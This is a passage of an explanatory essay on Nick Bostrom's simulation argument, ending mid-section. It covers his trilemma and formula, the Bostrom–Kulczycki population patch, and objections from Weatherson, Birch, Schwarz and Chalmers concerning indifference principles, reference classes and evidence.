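# Philosophical and probabilistic objections to Bostrom's simulation argument

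## What does the simulation argument claim, and which steps are disputed?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the simulation argument in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, a 2003 paper in the Philosophical Quarterly. He concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at the present human level fail to reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilisation runs ancestor-simulations, or almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations. This three-part claim is usually called the trilemma.

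A civilisation reaches technological maturity, which Bostrom also calls the "posthuman" stage, when it has developed the technologies we already know to be physically possible, including very powerful computers. An ancestor-simulation is a computer simulation of the mental history of a whole population like ours, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious.

The idea that the perceived world might be an illusion is much older than the simulation argument. Descartes imagined a demon who deceives him about everything outside his own mind, and later philosophers replaced the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain in a vat and feeds it signals. These stories show at most that nobody can rule out the possibility, and a sensible person may still consider it very unlikely. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, stresses that he instead starts by assuming that the world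 is roughly as science describes it, and then asks what follows from the likely capabilities of future computers.

Readers need a few terms from probability theory to follow Bostrom's argument. A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. A conditional credence is a credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. For example, someone may have credence 0.3 in rain tomorrow, but 0.8 given that the barometer falls tonight. Odds express a credence as a ratio, so a credence of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. A reference class is the group of observers among whom a person counts herself when she turns a proportion into a credence about herself. A forty-year-old smoker estimating her risk of lung disease will get a higher figure if she compares herself with smokers than if she compares herself with all adults.

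### From computing power to a proportion of people

The argument begins with substrate-independence, the assumption that a suitable computation would be conscious whatever material it runs on. Bostrom needs only a modest version, that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. He assumes this without argument. In a newspaper article, *The Simulation Argument* (2003), he describes the assumption as widely but not universally accepted among philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists.

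Bostrom estimates that simulating all human mental history would take about 10^33 to 10^36 operations. That allows very roughly 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second for each brain, assuming 100 billion people who live for 50 years each. A computer with the mass of a planet, built with technology engineers can already outline, might perform 10^42 operations per second. Even at the upper estimate, it could simulate this history in one second with a millionth of its capacity. At one history per second, it would complete some 30 million in a year, and a mature civilisation might own many such machines.

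These figures cover brains, with little added for their surroundings. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that physical limits make a simulation of our universe nearly impossible, and Bostrom replies that simulators would not need to simulate all of it. They could fill in distant or microscopic detail only when somebody looks, much as video games draw only what a player can see, and could fix any inconsistency afterwards. Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, objects that these shortcuts save energy but require an enormous amount of design work, since somebody must still specify which details matter and when. This is a fair point about the effort involved, but if that effort merely deters mature civilisations, the trilemma already covers the outcome, because one of its three options is that almost none of them run ancestor-simulations.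 The premises about consciousness and computing power must instead rule out the case in which mature civilisations want to run these simulations but cannot.

Bostrom then does some counting. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach maturity. Let f_I be the fraction of mature civilisations that have both the interest and the resources to run ancestor-simulations, and N_I the average number that each of these runs. Suppose that an average of H people live in a civilisation before it matures. Each ancestor-simulation then adds H simulated people, so for every H unsimulated people there are f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulated ones. Dividing the simulated people by everybody gives f_sim, the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations. H appears in every term and cancels:

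f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The product f_P f_I N_I is the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. Suppose that one civilisation in ten matures, one mature civilisation in ten is interested in simulating its past, and each of those runs a million ancestor-simulations. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and f_sim is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. With the same number of simulations each, the product would be 1 and f_sim one half if only one civilisation in a million both matured and simulated its past.

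The trilemma follows from the size of N_I. If interested civilisations run an astronomical number of simulations, f_sim is close to one unless f_P or f_I is close to zero. The larger N_I is, the closer to zero f_P or f_I must be to keep simulated people in the minority.

### From a proportion to a credence about oneself

Up to this point the argument concerns how many people of each sort there are. A further step leads to SIM, the hypothesis "I am living in a simulation". Bostrom takes it with what he calls a bland indifference principle:

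Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Here Cr stands for credence and the upright bar for "given that". The formula means that someone who supposes f_sim to be x, and has no other information about whether she is simulated, should have credence x that she is.

Bostrom supports the principle with an analogy from genetics. Suppose that 60% of people carry a certain sequence in their junk DNA, the part of the genome with no known function. The sequence has no noticeable effects and no known correlation with any observable trait. Someone who has never taken a genetic test should then have credence 0.6 that she carries it. Her experiences differ from everyone else's, but none of the differences bears on whether she has the sequence, so they give her no reason to depart from that figure. Bostrom holds that the same reasoning applies to whether she is simulated. Simulated and unsimulated lives need not feel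 exactly alike, as long as nothing in them indicates which are simulated. He calls the principle bland because it applies only to a person's uncertainty about which observer she is, when the proportion of each kind is known. It does not require her to give two hypotheses equal credence merely because she doesn't know which is true.

Bostrom also uses the principle to answer an objection that the podcaster Joe Rogan raised with him in 2019, that we may live early, before anybody has built the simulations. He grants that this is possible. But if simulated people will outnumber unsimulated ones over the whole of history, and everyone guesses that they live before the first simulation, nearly all of them will be wrong.

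Nobody knows f_sim, so a person's credence in SIM has to be an average of the values f_sim might take, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she has credence 0.4 that almost no civilisations mature, 0.4 that almost no mature ones run ancestor-simulations, and 0.2 that almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. If f_sim is near zero in the first two cases and near one in the third, her credence in SIM should be about 0.2. She can accept every step of the argument and still think she is probably not simulated.

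### What Bostrom concludes and what others attribute to him

In *The Simulation Argument*, a reply to Anthony Brueckner in the journal *Analysis*, Bostrom (2009) separates the trilemma from the conditional claim that anyone who accepts its third option should have a very high credence that we live in a simulation. He denies having argued that we live in one, and adds that he thinks we are "probably not simulated".

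Others often credit Bostrom with a stronger conclusion than the trilemma. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing him on a podcast (*Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*), presented the simulation argument as the idea that we are more likely than not simulated. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, offers a new argument that we are much more likely to live in a simulation than not, and describes Bostrom's as an argument for the same conclusion. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, is more careful, saying Bostrom argues that we should believe this if we accept some plausible assumptions about the future. Assumptions are needed because the trilemma implies that we are probably simulated only if a fair share of civilisations mature and a fair share of those simulate their ancestors. Bostrom asserts neither.

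Some philosophers accept the reasoning but deny the added premise. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, argues that mature civilisations would avoid running ancestor-simulations out of self-preservation. A civilisation that cannot tell whether it is simulated must consider that its simulations, and any run by the people inside them, may exhaust the computer it depends on or provoke whoever runs that computer to switch it off. If mature civilisations generally reason this way, f_I is small and the trilemma holds even if we are not simulated.

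Bostrom's published statements about his own credence in SIM vary. In his 2003 newspaper article, he suggested spreading credence roughly evenly over the three options, which gives SIM about a third. In *Why Make a Matrix?* (Bostrom 2005), he called "something like 20%" quite reasonable. He gave the same figure as a gut feeling in a New York Times column, *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch* (Tierney 2007). By 2025 he spoke only of a "substantial probability" and declined to name a number, partly because a number could suggest precision he does not have. Harris reports that the philosopher David Chalmers has a credence of roughly 25%.

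### The error in the formula

Cancelling H tacitly assumes that civilisations that go on to run ancestor-simulations have about as many people before maturity as civilisations in general. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) pointed out in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that nothing in the original argument guarantees this.

The formula can be badly wrong, as an invented case shows. Half of all civilisations mature after 10^9 people have lived in them, and each of these simulates its history 1,000 times. The other half never mature, but last so long that 10^15 people live in each. The formula gives 0.5 × 1 × 1,000 = 500 simulated people for every unsimulated one, so f_sim = 500/501, or about 0.998. But one civilisation of each kind gives 1,000 × 10^9 = 10^12 simulated people and 10^9 + 10^15 unsimulated people, so the true f_sim is about 0.001. All three options of the trilemma are then false,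 because half of all civilisations mature, every mature one runs ancestor-simulations, and hardly anybody lives in a simulation.

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs, either of which they consider sufficient. One adds the assumption that civilisations that never run many simulations do not have astronomically more people before maturity, on average, than those that do. As an example, they allow a difference of up to a factor of a million. If simulating civilisations typically have 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need an average of more than 10^17 to exceed this limit. Even with 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that total would take about 100 million years, and they think a species would have died out or matured by then.

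The assumption is plausible, but it does not by itself guarantee the trilemma. The trilemma fails in the invented case above, where the populations differ by exactly the permitted factor of a million. Raising f_sim to 0.99 in that case would take about 99 million simulations per mature civilisation instead of 1,000. Wehr traced the problem to the appendix of the 2011 paper, where the proof uses a much stricter limit on the difference in population than the one stated in the text. He shows that if "almost none" means 1% and "almost all" means 99%, as in that appendix, the stated limit guarantees the trilemma only if a "significant number" of ancestor-simulations means about 0.99 trillion.

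By Bostrom's own estimates, running a trillion ancestor simulations is feasible. At 10^36 operations each, they would occupy one planet-sized computer for about twelve days. The repaired trilemma therefore stands, but one of its options is now much less surprising, because it requires only that almost no mature civilisation simulates its ancestors a trillion times, not that almost none ever simulates them. Wehr proposes a weaker conclusion that needs fewer simulations. If "probably simulated" means only more likely than not, and the two kinds of civilisation do not differ in population, 200 simulations are enough to show that at least 99% of civilisations die out early, or most mature ones run fewer than 200, or simulated people are in the majority.

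In the other repair, Bostrom and Kulczycki propose comparing only people at the same point in history, as measured by a "computer age birth rank". The person born closest in time to the making of the first one-megahertz processor has rank 1, the next closest has rank 2, and so on. Any history with such a processor and enough births contains exactly one person of a given rank, however many people live before or after. Suppose that both kinds of civilisation in the invented case build the processor. One civilisation of each kind then contains one unsimulated person of that rank, making two in total, and the simulations contain 1,000. The simulated share is 1,000/1,002, or about 0.998, as in the original formula.

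This repair works only if a person knows nothing else about herself that suggests she is unsimulated. Wehr argues that birth rank alone leaves out too much of what we know. For instance, we also know that we live on a single planet with nuclear arsenals that could destroy us. If civilisations in that condition tend to die early, people who know they are in it are less likely to be simulated than their birth rank suggests. The repair therefore keeps the formula by choosing a narrower reference class, and the result depends on which class is chosen.

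Later critics have concentrated on three places in the argument:

- The indifference principle. Weatherson distinguishes four ways of reading it and argues that none of them supports the step from f_sim to a credence in SIM.
- The evidence for the premises. Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, questions whether someone who takes SIM seriously can still rely on what she has learned about the limits of computation.
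- The counting of observers. Philosophers disagree about whether simulated people would be conscious, which observers belong in the reference class, and how much weight to give the possibility that nobody ever runs an ancestor-simulation.

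## If most people are simulated, must I think that I probably am?

Brian Weatherson accepts more of the simulation argument than most of its critics do. In *Are You a Sim?* he assumes that simulated people could be conscious, and he thinks they will probably far outnumber everyone else eventually. He rejects only the step from a high f_sim to a high credence in SIM. Bostrom notes that Weatherson therefore accepts the third option of the trilemma, which Bostrom does not accept. Even if Weatherson's objection is correct, it does not refute the trilemma, which concerns only f_sim.

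Weatherson asks why anyone should believe the bland indifference principle. He answers that it looks like one case of a general rule, which holds for any property Φ:

Cr(I have Φ | f_Φ = x) = x

Here f_Φ is the fraction of human-like observers who have Φ. Bostrom's DNA analogy relies on some rule like this, because it applies a conclusion about a genetic sequence to simulation. Weatherson considers four interpretations of the rule and tests them on Rat, an imaginary woman who is perfectly rational but otherwise much like us.

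### The suman example

Without any restriction, the rule that your confidence in having a trait should match the proportion of people who have it is false, as Bostrom agrees. Someone may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be confident that she likes them.

On the second reading, the rule covers only properties that Rat does not know whether she has. Weatherson's counterexample starts from something she does know. Last night she stubbed her toe while listening to bootlegs of the Go-Betweens, watching baseball, drinking vodka and thinking about the simulation argument in her rocking chair. Let C be the property of having had an experience almost exactly like that. Rat knows that she has C, and she is nearly certain that nobody else does. Weatherson then invents two words, "suman" and "him", which divide people up as follows:

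| | Has C | Lacks C |
|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated | suman | him |
| Simulated | him | suman |

Rat does not know whether she is simulated, and therefore does not know whether she is a suman, so the rule applies to both properties. Suppose she knows that f_sim is above 0.9. Almost nobody has C, so the sumans are almost the same people as the simulated. For example, if 920 people in 1,000 are simulated and only one person has C, there are either 919 or 921 sumans. The fraction of sumans must therefore be above 0.85. By the rule, Rat's credence should be above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a suman.

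These two credences mean that Rat's credence in being unsimulated is below 0.1 and her credence in being a him is below 0.15. Her credence that she is both simulated and a suman must then be above 0.75. The table shows that anyone who is both lacks C, so her credence that she has C must be below 0.25, even though she knows that she has it. Weatherson concludes that the rule is false on this reading too.

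The obvious objection is that Rat knows something relevant, namely that, since she has C, she is a suman only if she is unsimulated. The third reading is meant to account for this. It excludes any property Φ for which Rat knows that, if she has Φ, she also has some more specific property. This excludes being a suman, because she knows that if she is one, she is an unsimulated one. But it also excludes being simulated, because she knows that if she is simulated, she is a him, so the restricted rule implies nothing about SIM.

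Weatherson traces the difficulty to a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions give different predictions for emeralds first examined after the date. Although "grue" looks artificial, a speaker who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" could define "green" from them in the same way. Likewise, a simulated person is a him who has C or a suman who lacks it, so no restriction based on logical form alone can admit "simulated" and exclude "suman".

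Bostrom replied in 2005, in *The simulation argument: reply to Weatherson*, that his principle needs no special rule to exclude "suman", because it applies only when a person has no information bearing on the property, and C plainly bears on whether Rat is a suman. His reply relies on a judgement of relevance that no formal test supplies, but so does all reasoning from samples. Without such judgements, Weatherson's example would also defeat inferences that nobody doubts. Suppose that 95% of people carry the sequence in Bostrom's DNA analogy. We could invent a word for carriers who lack C and non-carriers who have it, and the same arithmetic would give Rat a low credence in C. Yet nobody would infer that an untested person may be confident she lacks the sequence.

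### Does ordinary experience favour being unsimulated?

On the fourth reading, the rule governs Rat's prior credences, the ones she would have before learning anything about herself. Bostrom's principle then needs two premises:

- Before Rat has any evidence, her credence in SIM given f_sim = x is x.
- All of her evidence is probabilistically independent of SIM, meaning that it makes SIM neither more nor less likely.

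Weatherson finds the first premise reasonable enough but argues against the second. He argues that Rat's evidence may include more than her experiences, that pieces of evidence can matter together even when none matters alone, and that we have no good reason to expect independence.

Bostrom replies that he needs a much weaker claim than the second premise. His principle concerns our credence in SIM given a value of f_sim, so he can allow evidence to bear on SIM by changing the likely value of f_sim. For instance, he grants that evidence of a hazard that destroys nearly every advanced civilisation would make it less likely that we are simulated. He needs the evidence to be independent of SIM only once f_sim is fixed, and even then only approximately.

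Some examples show how rough the approximation can be. Suppose f_sim is 0.95, so the odds of being simulated are 19 to 1. If an evening like Rat's is twice as common among unsimulated people as among simulated ones, the odds fall to 19 to 2 and her credence in SIM falls to about 0.90. To be 95% confident that she is unsimulated, she would need evidence 361 times as likely for an unsimulated person as for a simulated one. If simulated people outnumber unsimulated people 10,000 to 1, her credence in SIM is still 0.99 even after evidence 100 times as likely for an unsimulated person.

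Weatherson is right, as a matter of logic, that two pieces of evidence can each be irrelevant to a hypothesis but relevant together. When two fair coins are tossed, the probability that they match is one half. It stays at one half if we learn only that the first landed heads, or only that the second did, but learning both makes a match certain. Bostrom therefore needs Rat's experience as a whole to be approximately independent of SIM. Weatherson does not describe any combination of experiences that would be evidence against SIM in this way.

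His complaint that we have no reason to assume independence is more serious. We may have no reason to think that Rat's evening is more likely for an unsimulated person than for a simulated one, but this does not give us a reason to think it equally likely. In a related paper, *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005), he objects that people who adopt indifference principles usually confuse risk, where the probabilities are known, with uncertainty, where they are not. But ancestor-simulations do give us a reason to think it equally likely, because they reproduce the mental history of a population like ours, so evenings like Rat's should be about as common in them as in unsimulated history.

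That reason weakens if simulators depart from history. Bostrom suggests that they might be more interested in famous or powerful people than in everybody else, which would give such people an extra reason to think they are simulated. But someone who wants to remain confident that she is unsimulated needs strong evidence in the other direction.

Weatherson also finds it odd that Rat's evidence should leave unchanged her credence in a natural hypothesis, that she is human, while cutting her credence in a contrived one, that she is a suman, from above 0.9 to below 0.15. He concludes from Goodman's puzzle that natural hypotheses should be especially sensitive to evidence. But carrying a particular genetic sequence is also a natural property, and an untested person's ordinary experience can be entirely irrelevant to whether they carry it.

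### Counting only people with exactly my experiences

Weatherson (2004), in *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, also objects that Bostrom counts the wrong people. Weatherson knows that he is not feeling cold, so he can't be one of the people who are. He thinks it is more plausible to spread his credence only over beings whose experiences he could not tell apart from his own. Experience is so varied that he may be the only such being. If he is, and he is material rather than simulated, then everyone in the group is material, and spreading his credence evenly over it gives him credence 1 that he is material.

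Commenters objected that Weatherson had assumed what he wanted to prove. He replied that he was not trying to convince a sceptic. Bostrom's argument starts from our ordinary beliefs about the world, so Weatherson thinks he may keep his ordinary belief that he is material until somebody gives him a reason to drop it.

In a group of one, the simulated proportion is either 0 or 1, but the argument is about how confident its member should be of each. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers proposes using the expected proportion, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. He argues that this equals the expected proportion among human-like beings generally, unless something in the person's experience is a sign of being simulated or unsimulated. He includes any such signs in his definition of "human-like". If 95% of human-like beings are simulated and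 Rat's experience contains no further sign, the expected proportion for her group of one is also 0.95.

Narrowing the reference class therefore helps Weatherson only if Rat may include the fact that she is unsimulated in her evidence. It also creates a problem for defenders of the simulation argument because, as Thomas notes, a very narrow reference class is less likely to contain many simulated people.

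### What counts as evidence

Weatherson's remaining reason for doubting independence is that Rat's evidence may include more than her experiences. One version of this argument uses evidential externalism, the view that my evidence can depend on the world around me as well as on how things seem to me. On this view, someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one, even if neither can tell the difference. If Rat is unsimulated, she sees real tables and chairs, while a simulated person with the same experiences does not. Her evidence may then entail that she is unsimulated. Weatherson also offers an internalist version, in which the extra evidence lies in Rat's own body. It follows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that our evidence consists of stimulations of our sense organs. If Rat's evidence includes the stimulation of her eyes, it rules out SIM,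 because simulated people have only simulated eyes.

Weatherson argues in his post that Rat may be able to use this evidence even though she would believe the same thing if she were simulated. Someone who cannot tell two situations apart while in one of them may still be able to do so while in the other. After two martinis, he can tell that it is safe to walk down steep steps, even though after four he cannot tell that his abilities are worse than they were after two. Similarly, an unsimulated person might be able to tell that she is unsimulated even though a simulated person could not discover that she is simulated.

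Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), answers the externalist with an example. Suppose a reliable authority tells me that a drug is making half of all people, chosen at random, hallucinate normal-looking surroundings. I seem to see a cat, and I am in fact one of the people seeing normally. Chalmers says I should still be only 50% confident that I am seeing a cat. He points out that most externalists can agree, because they already accept that other information can defeat the evidence of the senses. Knowing that most people with my experiences are simulated would be such information.

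An externalist can reply that such information does not defeat perceptual knowledge. Chalmers cites the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who holds that somebody in a case like this might still know what she is seeing, even though it would be unreasonable for her to believe it. This is little help to Weatherson, who holds that Rat breaks no norm of reasoning by being confident that she is human. To defend that conclusion on externalist grounds, he needs the stronger view that her confidence can remain reasonable after she learns how many people with her experiences are simulated. The drug case makes that view harder to accept but does not refute it.

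Chalmers also questions whether simulated people lack the evidence that unsimulated people have. He argues that most of our beliefs would be true in a perfect simulation, because physical things are whatever plays the right role in the structure of the world. On this view, a simulated person really sees her desk and really has hands, though they are ultimately made of digital processes, so her hands would be no evidence that she is unsimulated. Many people find this view of reality counterintuitive, and Chalmers does not rely on it in his main reply to Weatherson.

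In his original paper, Bostrom offered two further considerations that do not mention evidence. The first is the point he later made to Rogan, put in terms of betting. If almost all people are simulated and everybody bets that they are not, almost everybody loses. The second is a sequence of cases in which 98%, 99%, 99.9% and then 99.9999% of people are simulated. If everyone were simulated, I could deduce that I was. Bostrom finds it plausible that my credence that I am simulated should gradually approach certainty as the fraction approaches 100%.

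Externalists can answer both with the case of Napoleon. Suppose that 10,000 deluded people have believed they were Napoleon, and that Napoleon knows this. He need not lower his credence that he is Napoleon to about one in 10,000, because his grounds are better than theirs. His grounds would stay the same if there were more deluded people, so his credence need not fall as their number grows. The betting argument gives him no reason to lower it either, since an externalist would advise Napoleon to bet that he is Napoleon and the others to bet that they are not.

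The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Napoleon's experiences differ from theirs. Armies obey him, and he is not deluded. A closer parallel is Dr. Evil, who learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him with exactly his experiences. Elga argues in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* that he should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original, although many philosophers disagree. Bostrom's counterexample to externalism is a person who moves in and out of a simulation on alternate days without noticing. If she bets every day that she is outside, she loses half her bets. The betting and limiting cases show that externalism has unwelcome consequences, but someone who accepts them can consistently reject Bostrom's principle.

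### Is a rich and coherent life a sign of being unsimulated?

Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?* (2026), claims to have evidence against SIM that does not depend on externalism. He argues that most programs that could generate a person's experiences would generate poor, fragmented and chaotic ones. His own are rich and coherent, which he thinks is more likely if he is not simulated. He considers the objection that simulators would want to produce rich experiences, and replies that we have no right to assume this in advance, or even that anybody runs the simulations.

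His argument may hold for simulations in general, but f_sim already takes the richness of our experience into account. If there were one unsimulated person, 100 people in ancestor-simulations and 100,000 simulated beings with chaotic experiences, only about one simulated being in 1,000 would have a coherent life. Coherence would then be strong evidence of being unsimulated, yet 100 of the 101 beings with coherent lives would be simulated. f_sim is the simulated fraction of these 101 alone, because it covers only observers with human-type experiences. Once f_sim is fixed, the coherence of my experience gives me no further reason to think I am unsimulated.

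Schwarz also argues that simulation scenarios deserve a very low credence before we consider any evidence, because they either make our experiences deceptive or add a hidden layer of reality that we have no reason to believe in. He therefore rejects indifference even among beings with exactly his experiences, denying the premise about prior credences that Weatherson was willing to accept.

This is a real alternative to Bostrom's principle, but it is hard to maintain if we suppose that f_sim is high. The hidden layers then exist whether or not I live in one, so I can't use a general preference for simpler worlds to work out where I am. Elga sharply distinguishes ordinary sceptical hypotheses from hypotheses about which of several existing people I am. The drug case supports him. I should normally give almost no credence to the possibility that I am hallucinating a cat, but I should give it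 a good deal more once I learn that half the population is hallucinating.

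## Does the argument undermine the evidence it starts from?

The indifference principle affects a person's credence in SIM only if she thinks f_sim might be high, and Bostrom's reasons for thinking so come from physics and computer science. People learned those sciences by observing the world. If that world is a simulation, their observations may give them little evidence about the computer that runs it.

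Birch (2013), in *On the 'simulation argument' and selective scepticism*, makes this worry precise. He accepts for the sake of argument that simulated people could be conscious, but objects that Bostrom trusts our evidence about the limits of computation while distrusting our evidence about our own bodies, which seems at least as good. Birch calls this selective scepticism.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

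The objection uses three claims:

- **Good Evidence:** scientific evidence supports claims about the physical limits of computation.
- **Impoverished Evidence:** my current evidence does not support any empirical claim that bears on whether I am simulated, such as the claim that I have two real human hands.
- **Parity of Evidence:** my access to the facts about my own body is at least as good as my access to the facts about the limits of computation.

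If I have good evidence about the limits of computation, and my evidence about my body is at least as good, then I have good evidence that my hands are real. That contradicts Impoverished Evidence, so Bostrom must give up either Impoverished Evidence or one of the two premises.

If Bostrom gives up Impoverished Evidence, he keeps the trilemma but loses its connection to SIM. Someone with good evidence that she is flesh and blood should not base her credence on f_sim alone, just as someone who has taken a genetic test should not go by the percentage of carriers in the population. If he gives up Good Evidence, he loses his support for the trilemma, because he can no longer say that mature civilisations could run huge numbers of simulations. If he gives up Parity of Evidence, he keeps both parts of his argument, but he has to explain how people can know what a planet-sized computer could do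 without knowing that they have hands.

Impoverished Evidence is stronger than anything Bostrom needs. In his reply to Weatherson, he required only that a person's evidence be roughly neutral about SIM once f_sim is fixed. She may start with excellent evidence that her hands are real and lose it when she learns that most people with experiences like hers are simulated. In the same way, learning about the hallucination drug weakens her evidence that she is seeing a cat. Parity of Evidence could then be true before she learns about the simulations and false afterwards. But this helps Bostrom only if she still has her evidence about computers after learning about them.

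### Adding SIM to the trilemma

Bostrom answers this worry in his FAQ by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, the reality outside it permits simulations and contains at least one, and he says the third option of the trilemma is true. If we are not in a simulation, our observations of computers and physics are accurate, and the original argument applies. He concludes that at least one of the three options holds in either case.

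The first case works only if the third option means that we live in a simulation, which is roughly how the FAQ states it. But our living in a simulation does not imply that f_sim is close to one. As Birch points out, our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person, and simulated people might then be rare. Bostrom's two cases therefore support the weaker claim that SIM is true, or almost no civilisations mature, or almost no mature ones run ancestor-simulations, or f_sim is close to one.

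Birch raises two preliminary difficulties for this retreat. Bostrom would have to rule out evil demons and brains in vats without also ruling out SIM, and he would no longer be drawing a surprising conclusion from ordinary science, because he would be assuming a general scepticism from the start. Neither difficulty seems serious, because someone who gives demons and vats negligible credence can continue to do so, and can add SIM as a possibility while still considering it very unlikely.

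Birch's main objection is that the four-part claim sets no minimum for her credence in SIM. Suppose she has credence 0.7 that one of the first two options of the trilemma is true. The trilemma requires her to give at least 0.3 to a high f_sim, and the indifference principle then requires a credence of roughly 0.3 or more in SIM. The four-part claim is only that if those two options are false and she is not simulated, f_sim is high. Birch argues that to get the same minimum from it, Bostrom needs a new principle: on the supposition that f_sim = x *if I am not simulated*, my credence in SIM should be at least x.

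Birch tests this principle with a change to Bostrom's DNA analogy. In his version, I hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, but I also learn that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If I have no prior reason to think I am a non-carrier, I have no reason to trust the figure, and Birch sees no reason why it should set a minimum for my credence that I carry the sequence. If I do have such a reason, then I have other evidence about whether I carry it and should not rely on the percentage alone. He does not find it plausible in either case that my credence must be at least 0.6.

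In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter proved that the new principle follows from Bostrom's original one. In logic, "if I am not simulated, f_sim = x" means the same as "I am simulated or f_sim = x". This can be true in two ways. Either f_sim = x, in which case my credence in SIM should be x, or f_sim has some other value and I am simulated, in which case it should be 1. If p is the probability of the first case, given that one of the two holds, then:

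Cr(SIM | SIM or f_sim = x) = px + (1 − p)

Since x is at most 1, the result cannot be lower than x. With x = 0.6 and p = 0.5, it is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The person with 0.3 left over from the first two options can't go below the minimum either. She might give 0.1 to being simulated in a world where f_sim is low and 0.2 to an f_sim of 0.99, which makes her credence in SIM 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.3.

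Birch conceded in the discussion that the proof is valid and that his paper contained an error. He replied that "SIM or f_sim = x" leaves out part of our evidence, because it does not include whether f_sim really has the value it appears to have. His revised principle covers two cases. In the first, f_sim = x and the appearances are accurate. In the second, f_sim has another value and the appearances are misleading. He thinks appearances are much more likely to be accurate for an unsimulated person than for a simulated one, so even in the first case a person's credence in SIM could be below x.

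Adding numbers to the DNA case shows that he has a point. Suppose 100,000 people come from populations where the percentage of carriers is a whole number from 1 to 100, with each percentage equally common. Non-carriers hear the true percentage for their population, and carriers hear one picked at random from the same range. About 1,000 people come from populations where the true figure is 60%, and the 400 non-carriers among them hear "60%". So do one in a hundred of the roughly 50,500 carriers, or about 505 people. Of the 905 people who hear this figure, about 56% are therefore carriers. If I hear "60%", I should be slightly less than 60% confident that I carry the sequence.

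But the revision does not rescue Birch's conclusion. The figure falls below 60% because carriers and non-carriers hear different things. The parallel claim about simulations is that, for a given f_sim, unsimulated people are more likely than simulated ones to have evidence like ours. That would be an objection to the original indifference principle, much like Weatherson's, and would apply to both the three-part and four-part versions. As before, such evidence would have to be very strong to outweigh a large majority of simulated people.

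### Can simulated people learn the limits of computation?

The remaining option is to reject Parity of Evidence and defend selective scepticism directly. Birch considers three ways to do so.

One defence of the argument is that the limits of computation are the same whatever a computer is made of, so simulated people can discover them by studying simulated computers. Birch replies that the limits clearly depend on the material. Bostrom himself notes that computers made of nuclear matter or plasma might be faster than conventional ones. The limits also depend on the laws of physics, and the laws outside a simulation may differ from those inside it.

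A more modest defence is that simulated people can at least learn a lower bound on real computing power. A real computer must be at least as powerful as any virtual computer that runs on it, so if a simulated planet-sized machine could run many ancestor-simulations, a real machine can too. Birch answers that the simulators only have to make the virtual machine look possible, not build it, and they could do that by simulating a single observer's experiences. A simulated person can safely infer only that at least one civilisation could run at least one simulation.

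This seems right for the machines that Bostrom's argument requires, because nobody has observed one and our evidence for them comes from physical theory and engineering designs. A simulated person who checks the answer to a difficult calculation may well learn that some real computer performed it. But existing calculations are tiny compared with the 10^33 or more operations that Bostrom estimates for an ancestor-simulation.

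The third defence comes from Elga's work on duplicates. Suppose I learn that a brain in a vat somewhere in the world has exactly my experiences. I may then doubt whether I am the person or the brain. But both live in the same world, so the same laws of physics hold for both. If the person has learned those laws by accurate observation, and the brain has the same evidence, then on Elga's view the brain has good reason to believe in them too. So I can be unsure which of the two I am without having to doubt what I believe about physics.

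Birch thinks this would justify selective scepticism if I had reason to believe that my experiences occur twice, once in a living brain and once in a simulation. But the two sets of experiences must be identical. If I know that bananas have a different colour in the brain's experience, then doubting whether I am the brain or the simulation gives me a reason to doubt what colour bananas are. Even detailed simulations of human-type experiences are unlikely to match any real person's experiences exactly.

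He allows that a weaker condition might be enough, namely that simulated and unsimulated lives are equally reliable guides to the limits of computation, even if they differ in many other ways. He sees no reason to believe that this condition holds, because mature civilisations might enjoy creating people whose apparent laws of physics allow far more computation than the real ones do.

Ancestor-simulations in the strict sense would meet this weaker condition, because the history they reproduce includes what physicists observed. Deceptive simulations would make much difference only if a very large share of people with experiences like ours lived in them. Still, we expect simulators to be interested in their ancestors because of what we know about people in the world we observe, and someone who might be simulated cannot assume that the world outside the simulation is similar. Birch's reply therefore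 succeeds against anyone who claims to know the real limits of computation regardless of whether she is simulated, but not against someone who relies on those limits only on the supposition that she is unsimulated.

### Reasoning from the supposition that I am unsimulated

Thomas builds a new argument on that supposition. The argument usually attributed to Bostrom needs evidence that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones. Thomas finds it hard to imagine what could show this, since a simulated person has no experience of the reality outside the simulation. He therefore starts from the premise that, *on the supposition that I am not simulated*, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in my reference class is high. This expected ratio is a probability-weighted average, like Chalmers's expected proportion. For the reference class, he suggests people living on minor variants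 of 21st-century Earth.

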